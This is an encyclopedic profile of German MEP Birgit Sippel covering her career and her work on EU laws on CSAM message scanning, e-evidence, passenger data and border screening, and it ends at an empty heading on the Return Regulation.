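# Birgit Sippel: career and positions on data protection, policing, migration and AI surveillance

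## From local politics in Arnsberg to leading the Social Democrats on civil liberties

Birgit Sippel, born on 29 January 1960, is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD) who has sat in the European Parliament since 2009. Since July 2014 she has been coordinator of the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Parliament's centre-left group, on the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which means she leads the group's work there. LIBE prepares Parliament's position on most EU law about personal data, policing, borders and asylum. Sippel has led Parliament's negotiations on several of these laws, and since 2020 she has also held posts on bodies that deal with AI and spyware.

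### The union, the town council and the party

Sippel comes from Bochum, in the Ruhr, and has lived in Arnsberg, a town in the Hochsauerland district of North Rhine-Westphalia, since 1966. The fullest account of her early career is a 2014 curriculum vitae, *Birgit SIPPEL, MdEP*. According to it, she worked as a commercial employee in a metalworking firm, trained as a foreign-language correspondent and ran the regional office of an SPD member of the European Parliament before becoming a member herself.

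Sippel entered politics in 1982 by joining the SPD through its Neheim-Hüsten branch in Arnsberg. She also joined the Falken, a socialist youth organisation, that year, and IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, a year later. She sat on the union's committees and local board and served as a works councillor, a representative whom a firm's employees elect to deal with management.

From 1994 to 2004 she was a member of Arnsberg's city council, where she worked on social affairs and planning and chaired the committee on the economy and employment. Her focus was jobs and welfare rather than data protection or policing. She has stayed involved in those subjects as a substitute on the European Parliament's employment committee, a role she held in 2014 and still held in spring 2026.

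Her rise in the party overlapped with her years on the council. She sat on the SPD's federal party council, a consultative body of delegates from the regions, from 1996 to 2010. She became deputy chair of the party's Western Westphalia region in 2003 and chaired its Hochsauerland district organisation from 2005 to 2010. In 2010 she joined the state executive in North Rhine-Westphalia and its presidium, the smaller group that runs day-to-day business, and she was still on both in 2014.

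Those party offices matter more for a seat in the European Parliament than they might in a system with local constituencies, because German voters choose a party list and cannot reorder the names on it. The SPD puts up a single list for the whole country, while the Christian Democrats (CDU) run separate lists in the states. Sippel entered Parliament in 2009 and won re-election in 2014, 2019 and 2024. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *European Parliament election 2024*, the official federal result, shows her in fifth place on the SPD list that year. In *Themen der Plenarwoche*, her newsletter for the July plenary week, Sippel (2026) presents herself as the member for South Westphalia and North Rhine-Westphalia, the area she looks after, though legally she represents no district. Her current term runs until 2029.

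In Parliament her work shifted to home affairs. *Birgit Sippel*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), mentions two early disputes over data collected for one purpose that later became useful to investigators. One concerned the Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme, through which the US Treasury obtains records of bank transfers, and the other concerned Passenger Name Records, the booking details that airlines hold. The profile also mentions her support for directives on procedural safeguards, the minimum rights of suspects in criminal cases. She was a substitute on a special committee on organised crime, corruption and money laundering until 2013, and a patron of Fair Trials International, which campaigns for defendants' rights.

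### What LIBE decides and how a proposal becomes law

The European Parliament's *LIBE*, a short description of the committee, lists citizens' rights, discrimination, the processing of personal data and serious breaches by member states among its responsibilities. The committee also covers the "area of freedom, security and justice", the EU's phrase for police and court cooperation, borders and asylum, as well as the agencies that work in that area. The same members therefore write both the data protection rules and the police and border laws that limit them. Much of Sippel's work involves both.

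Annex VI of Parliament's Rules of Procedure sets out which subjects each committee handles, and the political groups decide among themselves who sits on each one (European Parliament, *Parliament confirms the list and size of its committees and delegations*, 2024). LIBE began the current term with 75 members.

Normally, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. When LIBE is responsible for a proposal, it assigns the file to one political group, which names a member as rapporteur to draft Parliament's position. The other groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the file for them. The rapporteur's draft report is a set of amendments to the Commission's text. Other members propose their own amendments, often hundreds, and the rapporteur and shadows try to merge them into compromises that can win a majority before the committee votes.

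The file then goes to the plenary, the full Parliament. If the committee wants to start talks with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, the president announces this in plenary, and a tenth of the members can force a vote on it. If nobody asks for a vote, or if the plenary agrees, Parliament's team, led by the rapporteur, and the Council's presidency try to settle a common text in closed negotiations called trilogues, with the Commission taking part. The result is not binding until both the plenary and the Council have voted for it. Many of the decisive choices are made in these closed talks, and a rapporteur who gives way there may have to defend the outcome to colleagues who voted for something stronger.

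In a recent LIBE file, the Commission proposed a directive on firearms trafficking in February 2026, and the committee later endorsed a report by Evin Incir, a Swedish Social Democrat. Negotiations with the Council follow that vote, according to the S&D Group's *S&Ds take aim at 'ghost guns' in new EU firearms directive*. Sippel was the group's coordinator for the committee, but Incir was the rapporteur, a role with different powers.

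### The coordinator's power and the rapporteur's

A rapporteur has power over one text. She writes the first draft, chooses which compromises to offer and speaks for Parliament in negotiations with the Council. But she must keep to Parliament's mandate, including any parts she voted against, and the shadow rapporteurs check that she does.

A coordinator's power starts earlier and covers every file in the committee, though only on behalf of one group. According to Petitjean's *Overview of political group coordinators by committee*, a July 2019 survey for the news service Agence Europe, coordinators prepare the committee's decisions, especially on procedure and on who becomes rapporteur. They also appoint their group's shadow rapporteurs and can mobilise its members for important votes. The S&D Group (2024) also expects its coordinators to chair its members on the committee, negotiate with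 the other groups and act as its spokespeople.

When Sippel presents a report as rapporteur, she defends a text that other political groups helped to write. Her comments as coordinator give the position of the S&D members on the committee, who elect her and can replace her. These positions may also be her own, and often clearly are, but a coordinator who regularly spoke only for herself would probably not last twelve years.

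The post also has limits, which the right's gains in the 2024 election made plainer. In July 2025 LIBE had to award two asylum files. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which includes the CDU, took the report on "safe third countries", non-EU states to which a government may send asylum seekers instead of examining their claims itself. The more right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists took the report on countries of origin that the EU presumes to be safe. Two groups further to the right supported the arrangement. Agence Europe's *Regulations on safe third countries and safe third countries of origin* reported that on 3 July the coordinators of S&D, the liberal Renew Europe and the Greens denounced it as a breach of the cordon sanitaire, the understanding that mainstream groups do not make deals with the far right. The protest did not change who held the files. On migration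 at least, the EPP could now settle who drafts which report without the Social Democrats, which left their coordinator with much less to bargain with.

### Twelve years in the post

Sippel became coordinator in July 2014, just after her first re-election. Petitjean's survey lists her as coordinator again in July 2019. In 2022 the group re-elected her "for the third time in a row", according to *Birgit Sippel*, a biography from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. That count would fit if the group votes at the start and middle of each five-year term, which would put the re-elections in early 2017, 2019 and 2022. The S&D members on LIBE chose her again after the 2024 election, and the S&D Group's *S&D Times* listed her among the new coordinators that July.

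She was still the S&D Group's LIBE coordinator in late 2026. The group's web page *SIPPEL Birgit* listed her in that role in April 2025, and *S&Ds*, its press release of 7 December 2026 on migrant smuggling, calls her "S&D LIBE coordinator". The European Parliament's website does not list group offices, but in spring 2026 its page *Birgit SIPPEL* listed her as a full member of LIBE, a substitute on the employment committee and a member of the delegation for relations with the Mashreq countries (Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria), much the same seats as in 2014.

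The S&D Group will probably vote on its coordinators again soon. LIBE elected its chair, the Spanish EPP member Javier Zarzalejos, on 23 July 2024 for two and a half years, according to Agence Europe's *Spain's Javier Zarzalejos succeeds his compatriot Juan Fernando López Aguilar*, so his term runs to January 2027. If the group chooses its coordinators again then, Sippel will have to stand again or hand over within weeks.

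### Posts on AI and spyware

Sippel took her first AI post in 2020 as a vice-chair of AIDA, Parliament's special committee on "artificial intelligence in a digital age", according to the OECD's *Birgit Sippel*, a biography she supplied herself. Parliament created AIDA to study what AI would mean for the EU and to make recommendations. Special committees do not write laws, and AIDA finished its work in 2022.

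That year Parliament opened an inquiry into Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its contents, and similar programs used by governments. Sippel joined the inquiry committee, PEGA, as a substitute. Substitutes can take part in meetings but vote only in place of an absent full member.

Her third post concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which Parliament passed in 2024. On 14 October that year, LIBE's coordinators approved a working group to monitor how the Act is enforced, and Bertuzzi (2024), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, already named Sippel as a possible member. She had the seat two days later, according to *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament's AI working group* (Bertuzzi, 2024). As a coordinator, she would have had a say in creating the group.

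LIBE shares the group with the internal market committee, and members of the legal affairs committee also take part. The group's co-chairs are McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the AI Act, according to Kroet (2024) for Euronews. Much of its work is questioning the people who apply the law. The European Parliament describes one meeting at which members discussed the AI Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, with the director of the Commission's AI Office. The group was still active on 4 March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor spoke to it about his new role as the authority overseeing the EU institutions' own AI systems (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*).

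None of these modest posts put Sippel in charge of drafting a law. On the AI Act, that task belonged to Benifei and his co-rapporteur, and any influence she had on it came mainly from leading the S&D members on LIBE.

### Files she led as rapporteur

- **ePrivacy regulation:** the Commission proposed these rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications in 2017, and they never became law.
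- **E-evidence regulation:** proposed in 2018 and in law since 2023, it deals with access to electronic evidence across borders.
- **Interim regulation:** this temporary exception to the ePrivacy rules, which lets message services search voluntarily for CSAM, dates from 2021. Sippel also wrote the 2026 report on extending it, on which the plenary voted on 11 and 26 March.
- **Screening regulation:** proposed in 2020 and in law since 2024, it governs checks on non-EU nationals at the external borders.
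- **Facilitation Directive:** LIBE adopted her report on the criminal law against migrant smuggling in December 2026.

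## Private messages: confidentiality and the search for child abuse material

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects electronic communications much as older laws protect letters. Companies that carry messages may not read them or record who wrote to whom unless the users consent or a law allows it. Sippel has worked on this rule since 2017, first on a regulation that would have widened it and then on a temporary exception to it. The exception is more contentious because it lets companies search private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

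### The ePrivacy Regulation

In January 2017 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. It would have required services such as WhatsApp, Skype and Gmail to keep messages as confidential as telephone companies keep calls. It also covered metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) and set conditions for tracking people through cookies.

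The file's first rapporteur, the Estonian Social Democrat Marju Lauristin, steered a strict version through Parliament in October 2017. It banned "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse tracking, and barred governments from making providers weaken their encryption. Sippel took over when Lauristin left Parliament that November. Parliament's negotiating mandate was already finished, but there was nobody to negotiate with.

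The governments did not agree on their own position until February 2021. Some wanted to keep room for national laws that make providers store traffic data for the police. Publishers and advertisers argued that strict consent rules would destroy the income that pays for free websites, and some governments were receptive. Talks began in May 2021 and stalled over much the same points. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement and considered the text out of date. The 2002 directive is still in force.

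### Why message services needed an exception

A 2018 telecoms directive brought internet messaging under the confidentiality rule anyway by widening the definition of a communications service. According to the preamble to the latest version of the exception, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates über eine vorübergehende Ausnahme* (2026), only the EU's general data protection law governed searches for CSAM in web mail and messaging until 20 December 2020; from the next day the ePrivacy Directive applied too, and it had no provision for such searches.

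Facebook switched off much of its detection in the EU. Over the following months, NCMEC, the American clearing house for companies' reports, counted fewer than half as many reports concerning the EU as before.

Sippel was rapporteur for the interim regulation that closed the gap, which Parliament passed in July 2021 by 537 votes to 133. It allowed providers to search messages for child abuse material but did not require them to. Those that did had to accept data protection checks, human oversight, a complaints procedure and yearly reporting. She presented the regulation as an imperfect compromise that would last three years, by which time a permanent law was supposed to be in place.

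No permanent law on detecting child abuse material was in place by 2024, so Sippel negotiated an extension of the temporary rules. Parliament had asked for nine months and the Commission for two years. The negotiators agreed to extend the rules until 3 April 2026, and Parliament approved the agreement by 469 votes to 112.

### Hash matching, classifiers and false alarms

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between two techniques. The first, hash matching, finds copies of images and videos already verified as illegal. An organisation that fights child abuse keeps a database of these files, each reduced to a digital fingerprint, or hash, from which nobody can rebuild the original. The provider computes the same kind of fingerprint for each file on its service and reports any match. The method cannot find material that nobody has yet identified.

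Providers use classifiers to look for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them. A classifier is an AI system that estimates how likely something is to belong to a category. It relies on patterns because there is no known material to compare the message with, and it can flag innocent messages or miss abusive ones.

Even a low error rate can produce many false flags. Suppose, for illustration, that a service carries a billion messages, 1,000 of them illegal, and that its classifier catches 90% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 messages correctly and about a million wrongly, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be right. Human reviewers can discard the false flags before anything reaches the police, but only by looking at about a million messages from innocent people.

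Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the provider uses the same classifier only in conversations where a user has reported something, and that these contain 100,000 messages, 500 of them illegal. The system flags 450 correctly and about 100 wrongly, which a small team could check. But the other 500 illegal messages are in conversations that nobody reported, so the provider never scans them.

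More than 800 scientists and researchers warned Parliament about such errors in an open letter, summarised in Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*. They wrote that current systems cannot reliably detect CSAM across hundreds of millions of users and produce many false positives and false negatives. They criticised the detection of both known and new material, so their criticism goes further than Sippel's.

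### March 2026: a mandate, a failed trilogue and a rejection

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception to 3 April 2028. LIBE appointed Sippel rapporteur on 15 January, eleven weeks before the old law expired.

Sippel's committee rejected the text on 2 March by 38 votes to 28, with three abstentions. Sippel and the other S&D members voted for it, as did nearly all members of two right-wing groups, the European Conservatives and Reformists and the Patriots for Europe. The EPP, the Greens, the Left and most of Renew voted against, presumably for opposite reasons, since the EPP wanted a broad exception and the Greens and the Left objected to scanning people without suspicion. As a result, Sippel (2026) had to recommend rejection in *Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, although she had voted in favour. An annex lists European Digital Rights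 (EDRi), two technology industry associations, Microsoft, Snapchat and X as the lobbyists whose input she used for the draft, but no child protection organisation.

The plenary did not follow the committee. On 11 March it backed an extension by 458 votes to 103, with 63 abstentions, but only until 3 August 2027 and on much narrower terms. The European Parliament's *Amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 as regards the extension of its period* (2026) contains the conditions:

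- Providers could search only for known CSAM. They could look for new material or grooming only after a user, a trusted flagger or a child protection organisation had reported a specific communication, account or interaction.
- The search had to be limited to users, or groups of users, whom a judicial authority had identified as reasonably suspected of a link with CSAM.
- Encrypted conversations and traffic data were off limits.

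The first condition limits what a provider may look for, and the second limits whose messages it may search. Sippel argued mainly for the first. In the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Child sexual abuse online*, she supported the exception as "a temporary, strictly limited instrument" and defended the restriction to known and flagged material. She argued that this scope was proportionate and would stand up in court. She did not mention the requirement of judicial suspicion, which went well beyond the scheme she was defending because it would have ended hash matching across a whole service.

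Negotiators met on Monday 16 March and failed to agree. In a statement the next day, which the European Parliament published as *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), Sippel blamed the member states, which she said had "deliberately accepted" that the law would expire. She said she treated new material and grooming differently because the Commission's reports on the law "lack clear proof of effectiveness". This was a shift from 2021, when the regulation she negotiated allowed searches for both.

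She still tried to save a narrow version. On 20 March, she and Irena Joveva, a Slovenian liberal handling the file for Renew, proposed *Amendment 30* (Sippel and Joveva, 2026) and a companion amendment. These would restore the restriction to known material, the exclusion of encrypted messages and the August 2027 date. They did not include the condition of judicial suspicion.

Parliament voted on 26 March. Patrick Breyer, a German lawyer and former member of Parliament for the Pirate Party who campaigns against scanning, reported that it first rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote (quoted in a later update to Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). Members then rejected the whole proposal by 228 votes to 311, with 92 abstentions. Many Christian Democrats, whom observers had counted as safe votes for an extension, voted against it. The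 exception lapsed after 3 April.

Sippel had said that voluntary scanning would then "no longer be possible". According to *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, an assessment by the German legal scholar Dreyer (2026), most platforms kept scanning without a clear legal basis, at the risk of liability. Because most scanning continued, the spring of 2026 is poor evidence of what happens to children when detection stops. The fall in reports after December 2020 is better evidence, though the number of reports does not show how many children were rescued.

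### July 2026: the exception returns

Most people in Brussels thought the proposal was dead. In late June Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola of the EPP, got the Council to send it back, according to *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch* (Rudl, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 2 July. The EPP asked for an urgent procedure, which bypassed LIBE, and on 7 July Parliament agreed to vote before the summer break, according to *Automatisierte Durchsuchung* in the newspaper taz (Bonse, 2026).

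This was a second reading, in which the Council's text passes unless a majority of all members (360 votes at the time) rejects or changes it. Members who stay away therefore in effect support the text.

Sippel's newsletter for that week gave the view of the Europa-SPD (the SPD's members of the European Parliament) and did not quote her. The delegation argued that a revived exception would delay the talks on a permanent law. It also complained that the Council's text dropped every form of targeting and did not protect end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

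On 9 July a majority of those voting supported rejecting the text (314 to 276, with 17 abstentions), but it survived. Several attempts to narrow it failed in the same way. The figures come from *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, the digital rights network whose input Sippel had declared in March.

| Proposal on 9 July | For | Against | Short of 360 by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 46 |
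| Search only specific suspects | 322 | 255 | 38 |
| No search for unknown material | 345 | 237 | 15 |
| No search for grooming | 346 | 254 | 14 |

Parliament secured one change, excluding end-to-end encrypted conversations from the law's scope, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). A last attempt to reject the amended text failed by 276 votes to 286, with 30 abstentions. Joveva called the encryption clause a "small victory" that was "simply not enough", according to the ALDE Party's *The fight for child protection and online privacy continues*.

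The Council accepted the change. The final text is dated 22 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament adopted amendments to extend the temporary ePrivacy derogation* gives 24 July for the Council's adoption and 31 July for entry into force. The derogation runs until 3 April 2028.

The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages or to audio. According to its preamble, nothing in it should be read as banning or weakening such encryption. Providers may again search everyone's unencrypted messages for known and new abuse images and for grooming. A person must confirm a new image or a suspected case of grooming before the provider reports it. Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. The Europa-SPD therefore got the protection it wanted for encryption but not the limit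 to targeted searches, on which Sippel had spent most of her effort in March.

### The case for searching more widely

Supporters of broad scanning argue that hash matching finds only images of abuse that someone has already discovered, so it misses a child whose abuse began last month and whose images are not yet in any database. Searching for grooming might also prevent abuse altogether. If the law allows searches only after a report, the child has to recognise what is happening and tell someone, because offenders who exchange new images will not report each other.

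This is the strongest objection to Sippel's position, and governments have pressed it. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net, 2026), which draws on a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, reports that at least nine countries want permanent permission to search for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line. Spain's representative pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. The Commission argued that some providers don't search at scale across the EU because the law is unclear. A coalition of child rights advocates has also called for a permanent legal basis that includes grooming.

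The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and works to have them removed, argued in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and respectful of privacy. Sippel accepts that kind of search, so the argument counts more against people who oppose all scanning than against her. Dreyer, who has serious legal doubts about the scheme, also concedes that mass scanning can find many abuse images.

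It is much less clear how many children this would protect. Sippel is right that a count of flagged images cannot answer that question, because it doesn't show how many images were new, how many were false alarms or whether anyone found the victim. The 2026 law requires providers to report their error rates, and member states to report how many children they identified and how many offenders the courts convicted. The Commission's evaluation is due at the end of January 2028, 18 months after the law took effect and barely two months before it expires.

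### The case against any general scanning

EDRi and Breyer argue that the scanning is "voluntary" only for the company. A person whose messages Meta or Google scans has not agreed to it and is not under suspicion. Dreyer objects that the exception lets private companies do what a state probably could not, because the EU's Court of Justice has accepted mass surveillance by states only under strict conditions. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, concludes that searches of private messages need a concrete suspicion and a judge's order.

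This objection also applies to the scheme Sippel defended in March. A provider that looks only for known images raises far fewer false alarms, but it still has to fingerprint every picture that every user sends. She answered that a strictly limited exception is proportionate as long as it is temporary. The European Parliament and Council come close to the critics' view in the preamble to their own law, where they concede that permanent, general and indiscriminate monitoring of all users' communications would breach the right to confidentiality. The exception began in 2021 and now runs to 2028, with one gap of under four months, so it is harder to call temporary than it was when she first negotiated it.

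The dispute is therefore over whether anyone can look for new material and grooming without searching everybody's messages. Parliament's position in March was that searches should happen only after a report, and only among users whom a judicial authority had already identified as suspects. That would work in some cases but miss offenders whom nobody has reported or suspects, who probably account for much of the undiscovered abuse. Sippel's argument holds as long as the gains from general searching remain unproven. It would be much weaker if the figures due by 2028 showed that classifiers help investigators find many children they would otherwise have missed.

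### The permanent regulation

The permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control 2.0", has been under discussion since May 2022. Its rapporteur is LIBE's chair, Javier Zarzalejos, but Sippel said in March that letting the exception lapse "bolsters" Parliament's mandate in these talks. The talks concern the same issue she fought over. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that by June the two sides were arguing over whether services may scan all users voluntarily or must scan suspects.

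A sixth trilogue on 29 September ended without agreement (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). In November the Irish government, which then chaired the Council, considered bringing in the leaders of the political groups. It complained that Zarzalejos had agreed to compromises that the other groups' negotiators would not support (Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Ireland denied contacting the leaders. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, said Parliament was holding firm because any law permitting mass surveillance would fail in court.

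The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but on 1 December a leaked Irish proposal showed that the Council's presidency wanted to drop the explicit protection for them in the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's own device before encrypting it. On the same day, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised a new open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

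Sippel's party, the SPD, is on both sides of this dispute. It governs Germany with the Christian Democrats, whose interior ministry supports voluntary scanning without suspicion, according to the campaign alliance Chatkontrolle Stoppen. On 1 December, the alliance wrote to the Social Democratic justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, asking her to ensure that Germany votes against such scanning. The member states' ambassadors discussed the legislation the next day, ahead of a trilogue planned for 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary exception stays in force until April 2028.

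## Police and border data: access, safeguards and migration control

Sippel has seldom flatly opposed giving police or border authorities personal data. In the legislation she worked on, she mostly fought over the conditions, above all who would check that they were met. Critics to her left doubt that such conditions last once a government has the data, and several of these laws are now old enough to check whether they have.

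### Bank transfers and passenger lists

Sippel had been an MEP for seven months when Parliament first voted on the Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme (TFTP). Through the programme, the US Treasury searches records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT could not pick out one suspect's payments, so it handed over large batches of records. In February 2010 Parliament refused consent to an agreement on sharing this data by 378 votes to 196, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010).

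Parliament approved a revised agreement that July by 484 votes to 109, according to Agence Europe's *In decision hailed by US President, Parliament approves Swift II* (2010). Europol, the EU's police agency, would check each American request, and an EU overseer in Washington could question individual searches, but data would still be sent in batches. In Greens/EFA's *SWIFT Agreement* (2010), the Green member Jan Philipp Albrecht criticised the mass transfer of data about people under no suspicion and the long storage periods. He blamed a grand coalition that included the Social Democrats.

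In 2013 the press reported that the US National Security Agency had been tapping SWIFT's data outside the agreement. Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, according to Maguire (2013), but had no power to suspend it. The Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach, and the transfers continued.

The dispute over Passenger Name Records (PNR), the airlines' booking details, was similar. Parliament consented to a PNR agreement with the US in April 2012. The Greens/EFA group protested in *PNR* (2012) that Parliament had dropped its earlier objections. Four years later, Parliament voted 461 to 179 for an EU directive that makes airlines send such records to police units in the member states, according to the European Parliament's *Use of passenger name record (PNR) data* (2016). The rapporteur, the British Conservative Timothy Kirkhope, said the directive would save lives and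 catch criminals.

Sippel, as her group's home affairs spokesperson, agreed that passenger data "may help" against terrorism and serious cross-border crime. The S&D Group's *New EU rules on airline passenger information* supported the proposal but called for clearer limits on the data's use. In 2022, six years after the directive was adopted, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a lawsuit brought by a Belgian human rights organisation. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it much more narrowly. For example, police may not keep a passenger's data beyond six months unless something connects that person with terrorism or serious crime.

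### How an e-evidence order works

Sippel had far more influence over the e-evidence regulation, as its rapporteur. Investigators often need data from a company in another member state, and they used to ask that state's authorities to obtain it. Evidence sometimes disappeared before they got an answer, as Sippel (2023), in *Guest editorial*, told the readers of the criminal law journal eucrim. The regulation lets them order the data directly from the provider:

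1. An authority in the investigating state issues a production order. A prosecutor can approve one for subscriber data, such as the name behind an account. Traffic data (who contacted whom, and when) and the content of messages require a judge and, in most cases, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.
2. The authority sends the order to the provider's office or legal representative in the other state. If it wants traffic or content data, it normally has to notify that state's authorities at the same time.
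3. The notified authority has ten days to refuse. It can do so to protect press freedom or legal immunity, because of a manifest breach of fundamental rights, because a court has already tried the person for the same acts, or, for many offences, because the conduct is no crime in its own country.
4. The provider preserves the data during those ten days and then hands them over if nobody has objected. It can do so sooner if the notified authority agrees.

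In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life, the provider has only eight hours to hand over the data. The notified authority then has 96 hours to object, and if investigators already have the data, they may have to delete them. A separate preservation order freezes data for 60 days while investigators prepare a request. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover.

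Under the exception in the second step, nobody has to notify the other state if the investigators have reasonable grounds to believe that the offence took place in their own country and that the person whose data they want lives there. This covers many ordinary investigations in which only the provider is foreign, so a second authority may never see a large share of the orders. Parliament and the Council signed the law in July 2023, and it has applied since 18 August 2026.

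### What Sippel gained and gave up on e-evidence

Sippel started from a much stricter position. Her draft report of November 2019 contained 267 amendments, according to eucrim's *EP Report on EU E-Evidence Legislation Advocates Strengthened Safeguards*. It would have required every order, including those that only preserved data, to be sent to the authorities of the provider's state. She also wanted to involve the state where the person under investigation lives, if that was a third country.

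The Commission objected that the double notification would slow down a process the law was meant to speed up. An analysis for the Cross-Border Data Forum, which studies how police obtain data abroad, described it as the core of Sippel's scheme and the main target of the Commission's criticism. Digital rights campaigners took the opposite view. In *E-evidence* (2019), EDRi asked whether she had managed to repair "the unrepairable".

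She argued that a second authority was needed because EU countries do not agree on what counts as a crime, or even as a serious one, and some governments cannot be trusted to respect fundamental rights. A judge in the investigating state is a weak safeguard if that state's courts also fail to protect those rights. She also wrote to the governments that traffic data can reveal as much as messages, since repeated visits to a website about abortion suggest a good deal about the visitor.

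The Council wanted notification only for content data, and did not want it to delay the order. Parliament's committee took a middle position in December 2020. For subscriber data and IP addresses (the numbers that identify a device's connection), the other state would be notified and could refuse, but the order would not be delayed while it decided, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament ready to negotiate with EU Council*.

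In the final deal, Sippel secured notification of the other state for traffic data and a delay while that state decides. She failed to secure notification for subscriber data and IP addresses, and she blames the member states and conservatives in Parliament for this. She calls those data only "ostensibly less sensitive". The case of an anonymous government critic supports her view, because such a person most needs to hide their name, and a prosecutor can now order it from a foreign provider without another state's involvement.

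Sippel is also Parliament's rapporteur on a planned EU-US agreement on electronic evidence. US law generally bars American companies from giving message content directly to foreign police, so without an agreement, a company that complies with an EU order may break US law. Negotiations opened in 2019, paused while the EU settled its own rules, resumed in 2023 and were still under way a year later. Sippel warned that protecting privacy would be "a whole new ball game" outside the EU. The mutual checks she had won depend partly on a shared charter of rights and a common court, neither of which covers the US.

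### Screening at the external border

Sippel was also rapporteur for the Screening Regulation, part of the 2024 Pact on Migration and Asylum. It covers people from outside the EU who cross the border irregularly, arrive after a rescue at sea or ask for asylum at a crossing point without meeting the entry conditions. Police must also screen people they find inside the EU who entered irregularly and escaped the checks at the border. Officials have seven days to complete the screening at the border and three days inland.

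They first make a basic health check and look for signs of vulnerability, such as torture or trafficking. They establish the person's identity, take fingerprints and a facial image from anyone aged six or over who is not already registered, and search several databases for security risks. At the end they fill in a form and send the person on to an asylum or return procedure. Three of the EU's databases are especially important here:

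| Database | What it holds | What a match may show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | Alerts on wanted or missing people, entry bans, return decisions and stolen objects, with photographs and fingerprints where available | A state wants to arrest the person or has banned them |
| Visa Information System (VIS) | Visa applications and decisions, with the applicant's photograph and fingerprints | The person once applied for a visa, perhaps under another name |
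| Eurodac | Fingerprints and facial images of asylum seekers and of people who entered or stayed irregularly | Another state has already registered the person |

Officials also consult data held by Europol and Interpol. Sippel defended the data collection itself. In an interview for *Our commitment does not end here* (2024), published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD, she argued that universal registration would mean "we in the EU always know who is entering the country". Supporters of the pact further to the right wanted the same checks for a different reason. Lena Düpont of the EPP, another of the pact's rapporteurs, argued that solidarity between member states required legal firmness and the systematic expulsion of rejected migrants.

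In return, Sippel proposed a stronger independent monitoring body and changes to stop screening from leading to systematic detention, according to the S&D Group's *S&Ds determined to strengthen monitoring mechanism to stop pushbacks at EU borders*. Pushbacks are expulsions at the border that give people no chance to ask for asylum. Parliament's 2023 mandate would have extended the monitoring to border surveillance, where many pushbacks allegedly happen.

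Under the final law, every member state must set up an independent body that can make unannounced visits, speak to people and investigate complaints. The body is only required to monitor screening, so its duty does not cover cases where guards push a boat back before anyone registers the passengers. Governments may widen its remit, but those accused of pushbacks have the least reason to do so.

Sippel got less on detention. People at the border have not legally entered the country during screening, and governments must make sure they stay available, which in practice can mean holding them in a closed centre. Sippel said her group fought the risk of disproportionate detention in the border procedures "right to the end" and lost.

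ECRE (2025), a European alliance of refugee organisations, welcomed stronger safeguards such as the vulnerability checks but concluded that the monitoring only partly made up for the risks to fundamental rights. ECRE's Catherine Woollard titled her Ebert foundation article on the pact "It is done – and we lost". Other NGOs, including PICUM, a network that works with undocumented migrants, warned that screening inside the country would encourage racial profiling, since police have to decide whom to stop before they know anyone's status.

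Sippel thought the existing situation was worse. Governments were already pushing people back, often without punishment, and applying EU asylum law only sporadically. She argued that clear rules and a first binding duty on states to help one another were worth the concessions. Her argument depends on governments following the new rules better than they followed the old ones. Two days before the pact began to apply on 12 June 2026, she told journalists that "nearly no Member State is ready to 100%", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament steps up pressure on Member States*.

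### Rejecting the Return Regulation

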